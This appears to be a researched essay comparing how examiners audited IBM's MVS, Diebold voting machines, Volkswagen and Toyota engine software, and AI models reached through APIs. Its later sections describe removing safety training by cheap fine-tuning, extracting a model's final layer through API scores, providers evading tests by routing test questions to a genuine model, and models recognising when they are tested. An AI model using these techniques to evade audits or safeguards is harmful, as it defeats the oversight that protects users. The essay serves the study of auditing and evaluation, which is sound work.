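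A hole in MVS became public in May 1990, between the NSA team's two rounds of tests. Landwehr and colleagues report that a user could claim exclusive use of files without having permission to open them, and so lock other people out of system logs or log-on procedures. They thought someone had probably left out a permission check, but without the kind of design information available to the NSA's team, they could not be certain whether the mistake was in the design or the code. The NSA's evaluators do not mention the hole in their account of security testing or in their closing comments, so readers cannot tell from either whether the rated version had it.

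A B1 rating also provided less assurance than its wording suggests. Under the criteria, evaluators had to look for all flaws of the kinds described, but they were required to try to break in only for ratings of B2 and above. Weissman, drawing on twenty years of experience, writes that systems rated from C1 to B1 have "weak resistance to attack" and belong in places where guards, locked rooms and vetted staff provide most of the protection.

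The rating applied only to the exact version the team had examined. IBM sent out fixes for MVS about every six weeks, and a site that installed any fix the team had not evaluated was no longer running a rated system. Customers therefore had to choose between keeping the rating and installing the latest repairs, even when a repair closed a security hole. The centre had a programme for keeping ratings up to date, but IBM declined to join it and promised instead to keep supplying the old, rated version alongside newer ones.

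Customers could also undermine a rated system by adding other companies' software. Some database packages had to run with special privileges on MVS. Landwehr and colleagues cite a 1983 study that found an add-on routine that let users give their own programs the same privileges.

### The Common Criteria

In the late 1990s the United States and several other countries began to replace their national schemes with the Common Criteria, an international standard. It was meant to reduce cost and delay mainly by sharing the work. Commercial laboratories do most of the evaluations, government bodies check them and issue certificates, and participating countries accept many of one another's certificates. The vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which makes the evaluators less independent than the NSA's team was. The vendor also writes the security target, which defines the threats the product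 is supposed to resist. At the fourth of the seven assurance levels and above, the vendor must show the evaluators source code, but customers still have no right to see it.

IBM has also put RACF through this scheme, and the Italian government body OCSI certified it on September 16, 2019 (*Certification Report IBM RACF for z/OS Version 2 Release 3*, 2019). The certificate covered only Version 2 Release 3 and expired after five years. The certificate database sec-certs now lists it as archived. Vendors can ask to extend a certificate to a slightly changed version, but a larger change requires a new evaluation. The public can read the certification report and a public version of the security target, but the laboratory's detailed technical report normally stays with the laboratory, the vendor and the government body.

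## Voting machines and car software examined with and without source code

The approval process for American voting machines was similarly private in the early 2000s. Laboratories tested the machines against federal guidelines, but neither the laboratories nor the manufacturers published the analyses or the source code. In 2003, some source code from one manufacturer, Diebold, appeared on the internet. Over the next four years, researchers examined Diebold's machines with and without source code, so their findings help show what the code adds.

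### Diebold's leaked source code

The leaked code ran the AccuVote-TS, a touchscreen machine that kept no paper record of votes. In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) studied a 49,609-line version from April 2002. They first published their findings in July 2003.

To use the machine, a voter inserted a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip. After the vote, the machine sent the card a command to change its status to cancelled, so that nobody could vote with it again. But the machine had no secure way to distinguish real cards from fake ones. An attacker could program a card to give the expected replies and ignore the cancel command, then use it to vote repeatedly. Officials might notice that the totals were wrong. If 500 people had signed in and the machine held 520 votes, at least 20 were false, but the records would not show which ones.

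An attacker could learn the expected replies by fitting a small recording device between a genuine card and the machine. Kohno and colleagues concluded that outsiders could have discovered even their most serious attacks without the source code.

Other weaknesses were much easier to see in the code. Every machine running this program encrypted its votes and logs with the same key, F2654hD4, which had been in the source code since at least December 1998. Anyone who knew the key and had access to the files could read and change the votes. The machine also stored votes in the order people cast them, so a poll worker who noted the order of voters could later match names to votes.

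At a later stage, Diebold tried to hide this order by giving each vote a serial number. The program multiplied the previous number by 1,366, added 150,889, and kept the remainder after dividing by 714,025. Starting from 1, this gives 152,255 and then 349,944. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate each number from the one before, so the numbers do little to hide the order. A comment in the code credits the method to a Bruce Schneier textbook that warns against using it for cryptography.

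The leak included the programmers' change logs, which are not part of the program. The logs contain almost no evidence that anyone reviewed changes before they went into the product. One entry mentions a change made to satisfy Wyle, a testing laboratory, but that change concerned the layout of the code.

Kohno and colleagues did not have the code for the central system that added up results, and the leaked code might have been out of date. Maryland and Ohio then hired three companies to examine Diebold's machines. The companies confirmed the earlier findings and reported that many of the problems remained in recent versions, including machines Maryland had just bought. One company, RABA, tried some of the attacks in a mock election. In one attack, it changed the order of the candidates on the screen, and votes went to the wrong people because the results file recorded only a candidate's position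 on the list.

### What researchers could learn from the machine alone

Feldman, Halderman and Felten (2006), at Princeton University, obtained an AccuVote-TS voting machine from a private party and studied its hardware and software. They reported that more than 33,000 of the machines were in service, and that counties with nearly 10 percent of US registered voters planned to use the AccuVote-TS or a newer model that November.

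The researchers found that someone with one minute's access to a machine or its memory card could install malicious software that moved votes between candidates and altered every log and counter to match. If 100 people vote 55 to 45 and the software moves ten votes from the winner to the loser, the machine reports 45 to 55, but the total still matches the number of people who signed in. This makes the fraud harder to detect than extra votes from a forged card. The researchers also showed that such software could spread from one machine to another.

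The Princeton team had read the earlier study by Kohno and colleagues and built working versions of some attacks it described, so their success does not show what they would have found without any knowledge of the source code. But they could try each attack on a real machine, whereas Kohno's team had to infer from the code what a machine would do.

An examiner would need different materials to make each of the main findings about the AccuVote-TS:

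| Finding | What an examiner would need |
|---|---|
| The machine accepts forged voter cards | A machine and a genuine card |
| Malicious software can move votes unnoticed | A machine |
| All machines use the same encryption key | Source code, or object code and time to disassemble it |
| A simple formula generates the serial numbers | Source code, or object code and time to disassemble it |
| Programmers kept the same key for years | Old versions of the program, or the change logs |
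| Hardly anyone reviewed changes | Change logs |

Source code therefore sped up several findings, but none of them required it. Only the finding that changes were not reviewed depended on information that neither a buyer of the machine nor a reader of its current source code would have.

Reviewers can also use attacks on a machine to decide where to look in the code. In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) reviewed for California part of Diebold's source code, partly because others had demonstrated weaknesses in one of the company's ballot scanners. They also did so because the testing laboratories had reviewed the rest of the code but had not thoroughly examined certain scripts used by the machines. Voters would not have learned of this gap from a certificate for the whole machine.

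### California's review

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. According to Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Matt Bishop led the red teams, which attacked the systems as an intruder would, and Wagner led the teams that read the source code and the documents.

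The red teams compromised all three systems. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) states that they made no assumptions about precautions that vendors, the state or counties might take, such as seals and guards. Critics could therefore object that the attacks were unrealistic, because a tester alone with a machine can do things that a voter in a busy polling place cannot.

The source code reports, released a week or so later, answered part of this criticism. Blaze, who led the review of Sequoia's code, reported serious weaknesses in all three vendors' software. Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes his conclusion that the attackers had won because the built-in protections "simply don't work properly". The code review showed that the red teams had not succeeded merely through unusual access, and that a vendor could not fix the problem by repairing only the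 few holes they had used. It could not settle whether a poll worker would notice an attack.

Bishop called the shortage of time the review's major problem. The review began on May 31, according to the digital rights group EFF, and on August 3 Bowen withdrew the systems' approvals and reapproved them with conditions. If a machine crashed, for example, officials had to take it out of service, check all its votes by hand and reinstall its software.

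The California Secretary of State published the reports on the source code, along with a statement from Wagner about protecting sensitive details. The public could read what the reviewers had found, whereas the NSA's evaluators of MVS had mentioned problems without naming them. Members of the California team that attacked Sequoia's system later tested machines from another vendor, ES&S, for Ohio. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008) report that this study ended with a recommendation to decertify the systems Ohio used.

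### Volkswagen's response to emissions tests

Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to fool an examiner. Nobody had shown that Diebold did the same with its voting machines, though they were insecure. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, testers measure its exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. They follow a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the schedule is public, anyone can repeat the test, but carmakers also know exactly what a test looks like.

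In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. In May 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on a dynamometer. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, which suggested that ordinary driving alone did not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

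These figures showed that something was wrong but not what caused it, since a fault in the exhaust system might also have produced high readings. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, which weakens emission controls in normal driving, and the company admitted it. Technical details came from people outside the company. Felix Domke extracted and studied the software of a Volkswagen engine computer, and he and Lange presented an early account that year in *The exhaust emissions scandal Dieselgate*.

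In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues explained the mechanism in detail. A Bosch computer controlled the engine, and when the engine started, its software entered test mode if the temperatures and air pressure fell within wide limits, as they nearly always did. The software then compared the distance travelled with the time since the car had first passed a set speed. For each official test it recognised, it stored the shortest and longest distances that fitted the test at each moment.

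Suppose one of these bands runs from 4 to 5 kilometres after ten minutes. A car that has gone 12 kilometres along a motorway by then is outside it. Once a car had left every stored band at least once, the software switched to normal driving. It could then use other engine settings, including ones that sent less exhaust gas back through the engine. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs a filter that Volkswagen needed to last 120,000 miles. According to a legal complaint by New York State, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles if recirculation had not been reduced.

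This explains why repeating the standard tests did not help. The car stayed in its cleaner mode until the software could rule out a test, so mistaking an ordinary journey for a test only made that journey cleaner. A drive on real roads soon left the bands. The road testers only had to drive in a way that the software's designers had not classed as a test, and they could do this without knowing how the detection worked. AI researchers face a related problem, called evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested.

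Carmakers had used simpler versions of the trick before. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran with a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because official testers kept it off. The company paid an $11 million fine.

### What the car's firmware revealed

Contag and colleagues worked without Bosch's source code, using firmware, the object code stored in a device. They obtained it from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify cars. They also had Bosch documents, traded online by the enthusiasts, that described what each part of the software did and named its settings. The name of the test-detection part, "acoustic condition", gave no hint of its purpose, but diagrams in the documents showed how it worked. The researchers could not be sure the documents were authentic, so they checked important parts against the firmware.

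They then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to find the same mechanism in other firmware. It looked for code that used the elapsed time to find an upper and a lower value on two stored curves, and compared the distance driven with both. Analysing a typical firmware image took less than two minutes. Of the 924 images it analysed successfully, 406 contained a potential defeat device, and 333 of those had at least one active test profile. The researchers confirmed that the mechanism affected the settings for recirculating exhaust gas in 247 of the images.

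Firmware analysis also showed how the mechanism changed. Some Passat software from December 2014 included a check on the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. For three of its profiles, the software treated the car as having left the test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second. By then, California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen.

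CurveDiff could find only mechanisms like Volkswagen's. The researchers found a different one, based on a timer, by reading the documents and firmware for a Fiat 500X. The car trapped nitrogen oxides and had to clean out the trap regularly. The documents labelled one set of cleaning rules "homologation", meaning official approval. These rules could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started. After that, only the "real driving" rules could. The standard European test took less than 20 minutes, so it ended before the switch. Fiat Chrysler had said in 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting laboratory tests, and a timer does not strictly detect a test, but it can have much the same effect.

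A road test caught the Volkswagens, and a longer laboratory test might have caught the Fiat. Reading the firmware showed what triggered the change, which other cars had the same code, and which conditions a new test should include. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that dynamometer testing "is just not enough anymore".

### NASA's review of Toyota's software

The engineers who examined Toyota's software had the source code but were looking for a much rarer problem. From the 2002 model year, the Camry used sensors to measure the accelerator pedal's position and a computer to open the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine. The pedal had no mechanical link to the throttle. Some owners reported that their cars had accelerated on their own. At Congress's request, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated and brought in NASA engineers.

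Test driving was unlikely to reveal the cause of the unintended acceleration. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) puts the rate of reported incidents at about one per 1.4 billion miles. Toyota had reported 35 million miles of vehicle testing from 2005 to 2010. At that rate, the testing would have produced an average of 0.025 incidents, or a one-in-forty chance of seeing any. Many incidents may go unreported, but the true rate would have to be far higher for ordinary driving to reveal the cause.

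NASA had "unrestricted access" to the system's design and source code, along with six cars whose owners had complained. From mid-April to mid-August 2010, its software team studied more than 280,000 lines of code for the 2005 four-cylinder Camry. The team first worked at a Toyota site in Torrance, California, with a Japanese interpreter and software that made rough translations. They searched the source code for common errors with automated tools. They also used a model checker, which explores the different orders in which events can happen in a program, and built simulations that they compared with real cars.

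The team found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. In the accelerator pedal of a car from one complaint, they found a tin whisker, a tiny metal crystal that had grown between two electrical contacts. This was a hardware fault that source code could not have revealed. It could make the car jumpy, but releasing the pedal closed the throttle. NASA concluded that a larger unintended acceleration would require a second, very specific fault.

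In February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas (Automotive Fleet, 2011). He was treating a failure to find a cause as proof that there was none. A NASA engineer quoted by the U.S. Department of Transportation said only that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic cause. NASA itself was more cautious, writing that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system".

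### The litigation experts' review

Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software (software built into machines), reached a very different conclusion as an expert for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over the crash of a 2005 Camry. Barr and three other engineers from his firm spent about 18 months studying Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland, under confidentiality agreements. In his slides for the 2013 trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr argues that software faults could open the throttle and defeat the safety features.

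The Camry's main processor ran 24 tasks, small programs that took turns on it. Its operating system kept a record in memory of which tasks should run. If one bit of this record changed from 1 to 0, a task could stop. One task, which Barr calls Task X, worked out how far to open the throttle and ran many of the safety checks. If it stopped, another task could hold the throttle at its last setting, and the driver's pedal would have no effect. In a vehicle test with Task X stopped, a car set to cruise at 68 miles per hour accelerated past 90, and no safety feature intervened for 30 seconds.

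According to Barr, NASA had considered corrupted memory but thought the system was better protected than it was. NASA's report lists hardware that could detect and correct a changed bit, but Barr found that the car had none. *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (Ladkin, 2013) draws attention to the same point in Barr's testimony.

The two reviews also used different figures for how much the program used of the stack, a part of memory that serves as scratch space. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite nearby data, including the operating system's record of tasks. Barr says Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41 percent of the stack's 4,096 bytes, which would leave about 2,400 spare. Barr calculated 94 percent, which would leave about 250. His figure excluded functions that call themselves, which can use much more.

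Barr also examined a part of the system that NASA never saw, a second chip that monitored the main processor. Its source code belonged to a supplier, Denso, and a Toyota engineer testified that Toyota did not receive it. "Unrestricted access" to Toyota's source code therefore did not cover the whole product.

### Why the two reviews disagreed

Barr's team had much more time than NASA's and could build on NASA's work. In a statement published in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr lists tasks NASA had no time for, such as examining the operating system's internals, independently calculating worst-case stack use and running parts of the program in a simulator. Barr found the most serious problems in these areas.

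A difference in general ability is a less convincing explanation. NASA's team included the developer of Spin, a leading model checker, and had long experience of spacecraft software. Barr's team specialised in embedded systems, which probably helped it notice how a failed task could disable several protections at once. But however skilfully NASA analysed the source code, it could not correct a false belief about the hardware unless someone checked the chip.

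The reviews also had different standards of proof. NASA looked for a fault that it could demonstrate and that matched owners' complaints. Barr had to persuade a jury that a software fault had more likely than not caused one crash. Koopman (2014), another expert for the plaintiffs, notes that the plaintiffs treated 150 feet of skid marks as evidence that the throttle was open while the driver braked. The jury found against Toyota.

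Barr could not identify the exact defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. The vehicle tests showed what would happen if a task died, but did not measure how often tasks died on the road. Barr was also working for one side. Still, the findings on the stack and the missing hardware weaken NASA's case that the system's protections made a software cause unlikely, though they do not prove what happened in the crash.

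Other engineers could not easily judge the dispute. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how the government had reached its conclusions. Barr's source code evidence was confidential too. NASA and Barr even disagree about the watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor if the software stops resetting it, and nobody without the code can tell who is right. NASA wrote that the lowest-priority task reset the timer, so it would run out if that task could not run. Barr said that a routine triggered by the hardware clock reset it and would continue to do so after most tasks had stopped.

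### Copies the maker could not change or watch

The examiners had very different access to source code, but all of them had something to study that the maker could neither change nor monitor during the work. Kohno and colleagues had a copy of the program, the Princeton and California teams had voting machines, and the road testers had ordinary cars. NASA's team read source code at a Toyota site, where the company could see some of what they were doing, but the team also tested cars that had belonged to Toyota's customers.

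Volkswagen updated its test detection in December 2014, while California was investigating. Enthusiasts already had copies of its 2009 and 2010 firmware, which the update did not change, so Contag and colleagues could still analyse them years later. If the engine software had run on Volkswagen's own computers and controlled each car over a network, the company could have replaced it for every car at once and watched the road testers' journeys as they happened. A company that offers an AI model only through an API can likewise change the model and see every request.

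## What an API reveals about a model, and what it hides

In 2019 OpenAI let anyone download the weights of its language model GPT-2. It feared that people would use the model to write disinformation or phishing emails, so it published four versions in order of size, from 124 million weights in February to 1.5 billion in November, and studied the risks between stages. In 2020 it offered the much more capable GPT-3 only through an API.

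Outsiders did some of these studies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small gain between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse. It also had less to protect, because by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2.

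When it launched the API in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights. And if someone found a harmful use, OpenAI could cut off access, which it could not do once people had their own copies.

The first reason resembles IBM's wish to protect its programming investment. The second has no parallel in IBM's policy, since IBM's customers had computers that could run its programs. IBM's letter also did not mention misuse, and IBM could not switch off a copy it had already shipped. OpenAI later used its ability to cut off access when, with Microsoft, it disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using its models. OpenAI (2024) argues that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models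 on their own hardware. This is a good argument against giving the weights to everyone, but a much weaker one against letting an evaluator study them on the developer's premises.

Developers now release models in several ways. Many leading models remain API-only, but Meta, Mistral and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published the weights of large models. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models but kept its best models API-only. Developers also limit some models to approved users, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-3. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting security holes.

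### What customers get

An API can provide more than answers. What it provides varies between companies and even between one company's models, but the usual pattern is as follows:

| Part of the system | What a customer usually gets | What it could show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | All of them | How the system behaves on the inputs tried |
| Token probabilities | A few of the likeliest next tokens, for some models | How close the model came to a different answer |
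| Fine-tuning | For some models, on the provider's computers | How easily more training removes safe behaviour |
| Weights and activations | Nothing | How the model computes its answers |
| Raw reasoning | Often a summary | What the model wrote while working towards an answer |
| Provider's instructions | Sometimes a published copy | Which behaviour comes from instructions |
| Filters | Only their effects | Whether the model or a filter blocked a request |
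| Training data | A general description | Whether the model has already seen the test questions |

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, and otherwise begins its answer with "Sure". An auditor who asks 20 times has an 18 percent chance of seeing "Sure" at least once. An API that reports the probabilities of tokens (words or parts of words) could show the 1 percent risk in a single request.

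Fine-tuning can reveal faults that ordinary questions don't. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples. The training cost less than $0.20 and removed much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The researchers could therefore tell, without access to the weights, that the model's safety training was easy to undo.

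Hidden reasoning and hidden filters make test results harder to interpret. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and kept the original private, partly for competitive reasons. Appointed evaluators may see more. An auditor who gets a refusal may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked help the model would have given. The difference matters if the company's own staff use the same model without the filter.

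### Models that change or disappear

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would close public access to Codex, a model that writes code. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *OpenAI's Policies Hinder Reproducible Research on Language Models*, estimated that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. Without the model, nobody could repeat the experiments. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using it, but this meant they needed OpenAI's permission to check those papers.

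A provider can change a model without changing its name. Providers often offer dated versions that stay fixed for a while, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Each was given 500 prime numbers and asked whether each number was prime. The March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The apparent collapse in ability was a change in the usual answer, since neither version was really testing whether the numbers were prime. The API let outsiders detect a large change, but they needed a better test to understand it, and they could run that test only because OpenAI had kept both versions available.

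### Which model is answering?

A provider can also serve a different model from the one it names. This is easiest to investigate with open-weight models, which many companies host and sell access to, because a tester can compare a company's answers with those from the published weights. Some companies compress the weights to save money, which slightly changes the answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. It measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the two groups. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a question 80 percent of the time and a company's version answers "yes" 50 percent of the time. Two genuine answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two of the company's answers match with probability 0.5. A genuine answer and one of the company's also match with probability 0.5.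 The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.68 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.18. Identical models would give zero. With real samples, the tester shuffles the answers between the groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap this large.

To compare longer answers, the researchers counted the positions at which two texts had the same character. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. The test cannot show the cause, which might be compression of the model, fine-tuning or a mistake in the company's software.

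A provider that wanted to deceive testers could make detection much harder. If the company in the example used the wrong model for only a fifth of requests, it would answer "yes" 74 percent of the time, and the gap would shrink from 0.18 to 0.0072. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines this tactic and another in which the provider recognises test questions and sends them to the genuine model. It finds that tests based only on text do poorly against subtle substitutions. Token probabilities work better, but many services do not supply them. API-only models are harder still to check, because outsiders have no published weights to compare the answers with.

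Testers are sometimes given a different model from the one released to the public. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high position for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The model on the site was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one whose weights Meta released. Outsiders could discover the mismatch because they had the released weights. LMArena then ranked the released version, and it placed far lower.

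Identical weights can behave differently depending on the servers that run them. Anthropic runs its Claude models on four families of chips, each with its own software, according to co-founder Tom Brown in an investor video transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison. In August 2025, a configuration error on some of Anthropic's servers caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another error sent some requests to servers set up for a different use. Neither error changed the weights, so an evaluator who had inspected only the weights would not have detected either.

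Providers may also deliberately make a model perform worse. Anthropic disclosed in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable (a document describing the model and its safety tests) that the system would silently degrade its behaviour if a classifier detected someone using the model for "frontier LLM development". Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues from this case that companies should take guarantees about the running system as seriously as their published rules for model behaviour. Even with the policy disclosed, some safety research looks so much like model development that a tester could trigger the classifier by accident and mistake a weakened answer for the best the model can do.

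### Tests that the provider can see and stop

The provider sees every request, so it could learn which faults an auditor is looking for and fix just the examples the auditor tested before the results come out. It can also close the auditor's account. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film scenes. Midjourney banned Southen during the investigation, along with two more accounts he opened to continue it.

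Within days of releasing o1, OpenAI emailed users who tried to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning and threatened to cut off their access. One of these users was Marco Figueroa, who ran a programme at Mozilla that pays people for finding security flaws in AI. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in keeping the model's reasoning private, but its threats could also deter people looking for safety problems.

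OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 prohibited reverse engineering, as IBM's licence had from 1983, and also banned bypassing "safety mitigations". Testing whether a safeguard works requires trying to get past it, so ordinary customers who tested one this way breached the terms, even if they meant well.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed legal and technical protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* for people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers and would not suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a university or another independent body could vet applicants, or companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

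Several companies promised not to sue people who looked for ordinary security holes, such as ways to steal account data. These promises often excluded research into harmful or biased answers, and some let the company alone decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on circumventing technical protections. The office refused in October 2024, mainly because the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not remove.

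Companies invite some people to attack their safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their findings. The testing was useful, but OpenAI chose the target and the testers and could keep the results private.

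### Reconstructing a model from its answers

An API customer has nothing to disassemble but can learn something about a model's weights from its answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the whole final layer of two commercial models this way.

The final layer of a language model turns the model's internal state, a list of numbers h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The layer is a table of weights, W, with one row per token, and the scores are s = Wh. Software then converts the scores into probabilities. In Ada, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the state had 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. The 50,000 scores could not vary independently because only 1,024 numbers determined them.

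A small example shows how output scores can reveal the size of a model's hidden state. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the hidden state has two numbers, and the final layer computes the scores by multiplying the state by a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The state (2, 1) gives the scores 2, 1 and 3, and the state (4, 0) gives 4, 0 and 4. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so every possible set of scores lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. An outsider who collects enough scores can find this plane and, because it has two dimensions, conclude that the hidden state has two numbers.

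Carlini and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They sent the model more random prompts than the number of dimensions its state could have, and put the resulting lists of scores into a table. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to count the independent directions in the table, and found 1,024 for Ada. The same calculation produced the final layer, but only up to a change of coordinates. In the tiny model, for example, the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0) define the same plane as the original rows, and no number of scores can show which version the developer stored.

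The API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token, a feature meant for steering the model towards certain words. The researchers boosted a few unlikely tokens at a time until these appeared in the top five, compared them with a reference token, and subtracted the known boost. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the complete list of scores.

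Recovering the final layers of Ada and a second model, Babbage, cost less than $20. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct. The researchers also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting that model's whole final layer would cost less than $2,000, but did not do it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper came out. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers' boosts from affecting the reported probabilities.

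The attack reveals far less about a model than disassembly reveals about a program. A disassembler works on every instruction, whereas the attack recovered one layer, and only while the provider's API allowed it. The final layer of the largest version of GPT-3 would contain about 618 million of its 175 billion weights, or 0.35 percent, based on the dimensions OpenAI published. An auditor could learn from that layer how the model turns its last internal state into words, but little about how it arrived at that state, which the auditor would need to know to look for hidden behaviour.

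The attack could still have helped auditors in another way, by showing when a provider had changed its model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently studied the same geometry in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They pointed out that each model's scores lie in their own space, which outsiders could use as a signature to detect such changes. They suggested that providers might consider this a useful feature. When OpenAI blocked the attack to stop people from copying its weights, it also made this check harder.

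Outsiders can instead train a new model to imitate an API-only model's answers, a process called distillation. AI companies accused rivals of doing this in 2026, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The imitation may be a good product, but it is a poor substitute for the original in an audit. If the original misbehaves only after a rare phrase that never appeared in the imitation's training examples, the imitation will probably not react to that phrase.

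### Proofs of which model answered

An evaluator who cannot get the weights may still want assurance that customers are using the model the evaluator tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this assurance as a benefit of verifiable inference, methods that let an outsider check which model produced an answer. Some of these methods add little overhead but need the weights. For instance, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses a model's activations into a short code. A checker then reruns the model and compares its activations with the code, which works well for open weights but not for an outsider testing an API-only model.

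Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem because they can keep the weights secret, but they have required a great deal of computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best such methods were thousands of times slower than running the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues also called the amount of computation prohibitive and looked for lighter methods. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic presented a much faster system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

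The provider first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. After the model answers a request, the provider reruns the calculation, records the steps and produces a proof that the committed weights give that answer. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the answer. For the one-weight model that multiplies by 2.984, the proof would show that the committed weight turns 2 into 5.968. The proof would not reveal the weight, but with a model this small anyone could find it by dividing 5.968 by 2.

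FlashProve's proofs are zkSNARKs, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Such proofs generally turn a long calculation into equations between polynomials and test them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker picks a point at random from trillions of trillions, a false equation will almost certainly fail, so the customer can check the calculation without repeating it.

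Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes and would cover roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, then produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, though on much less powerful hardware.

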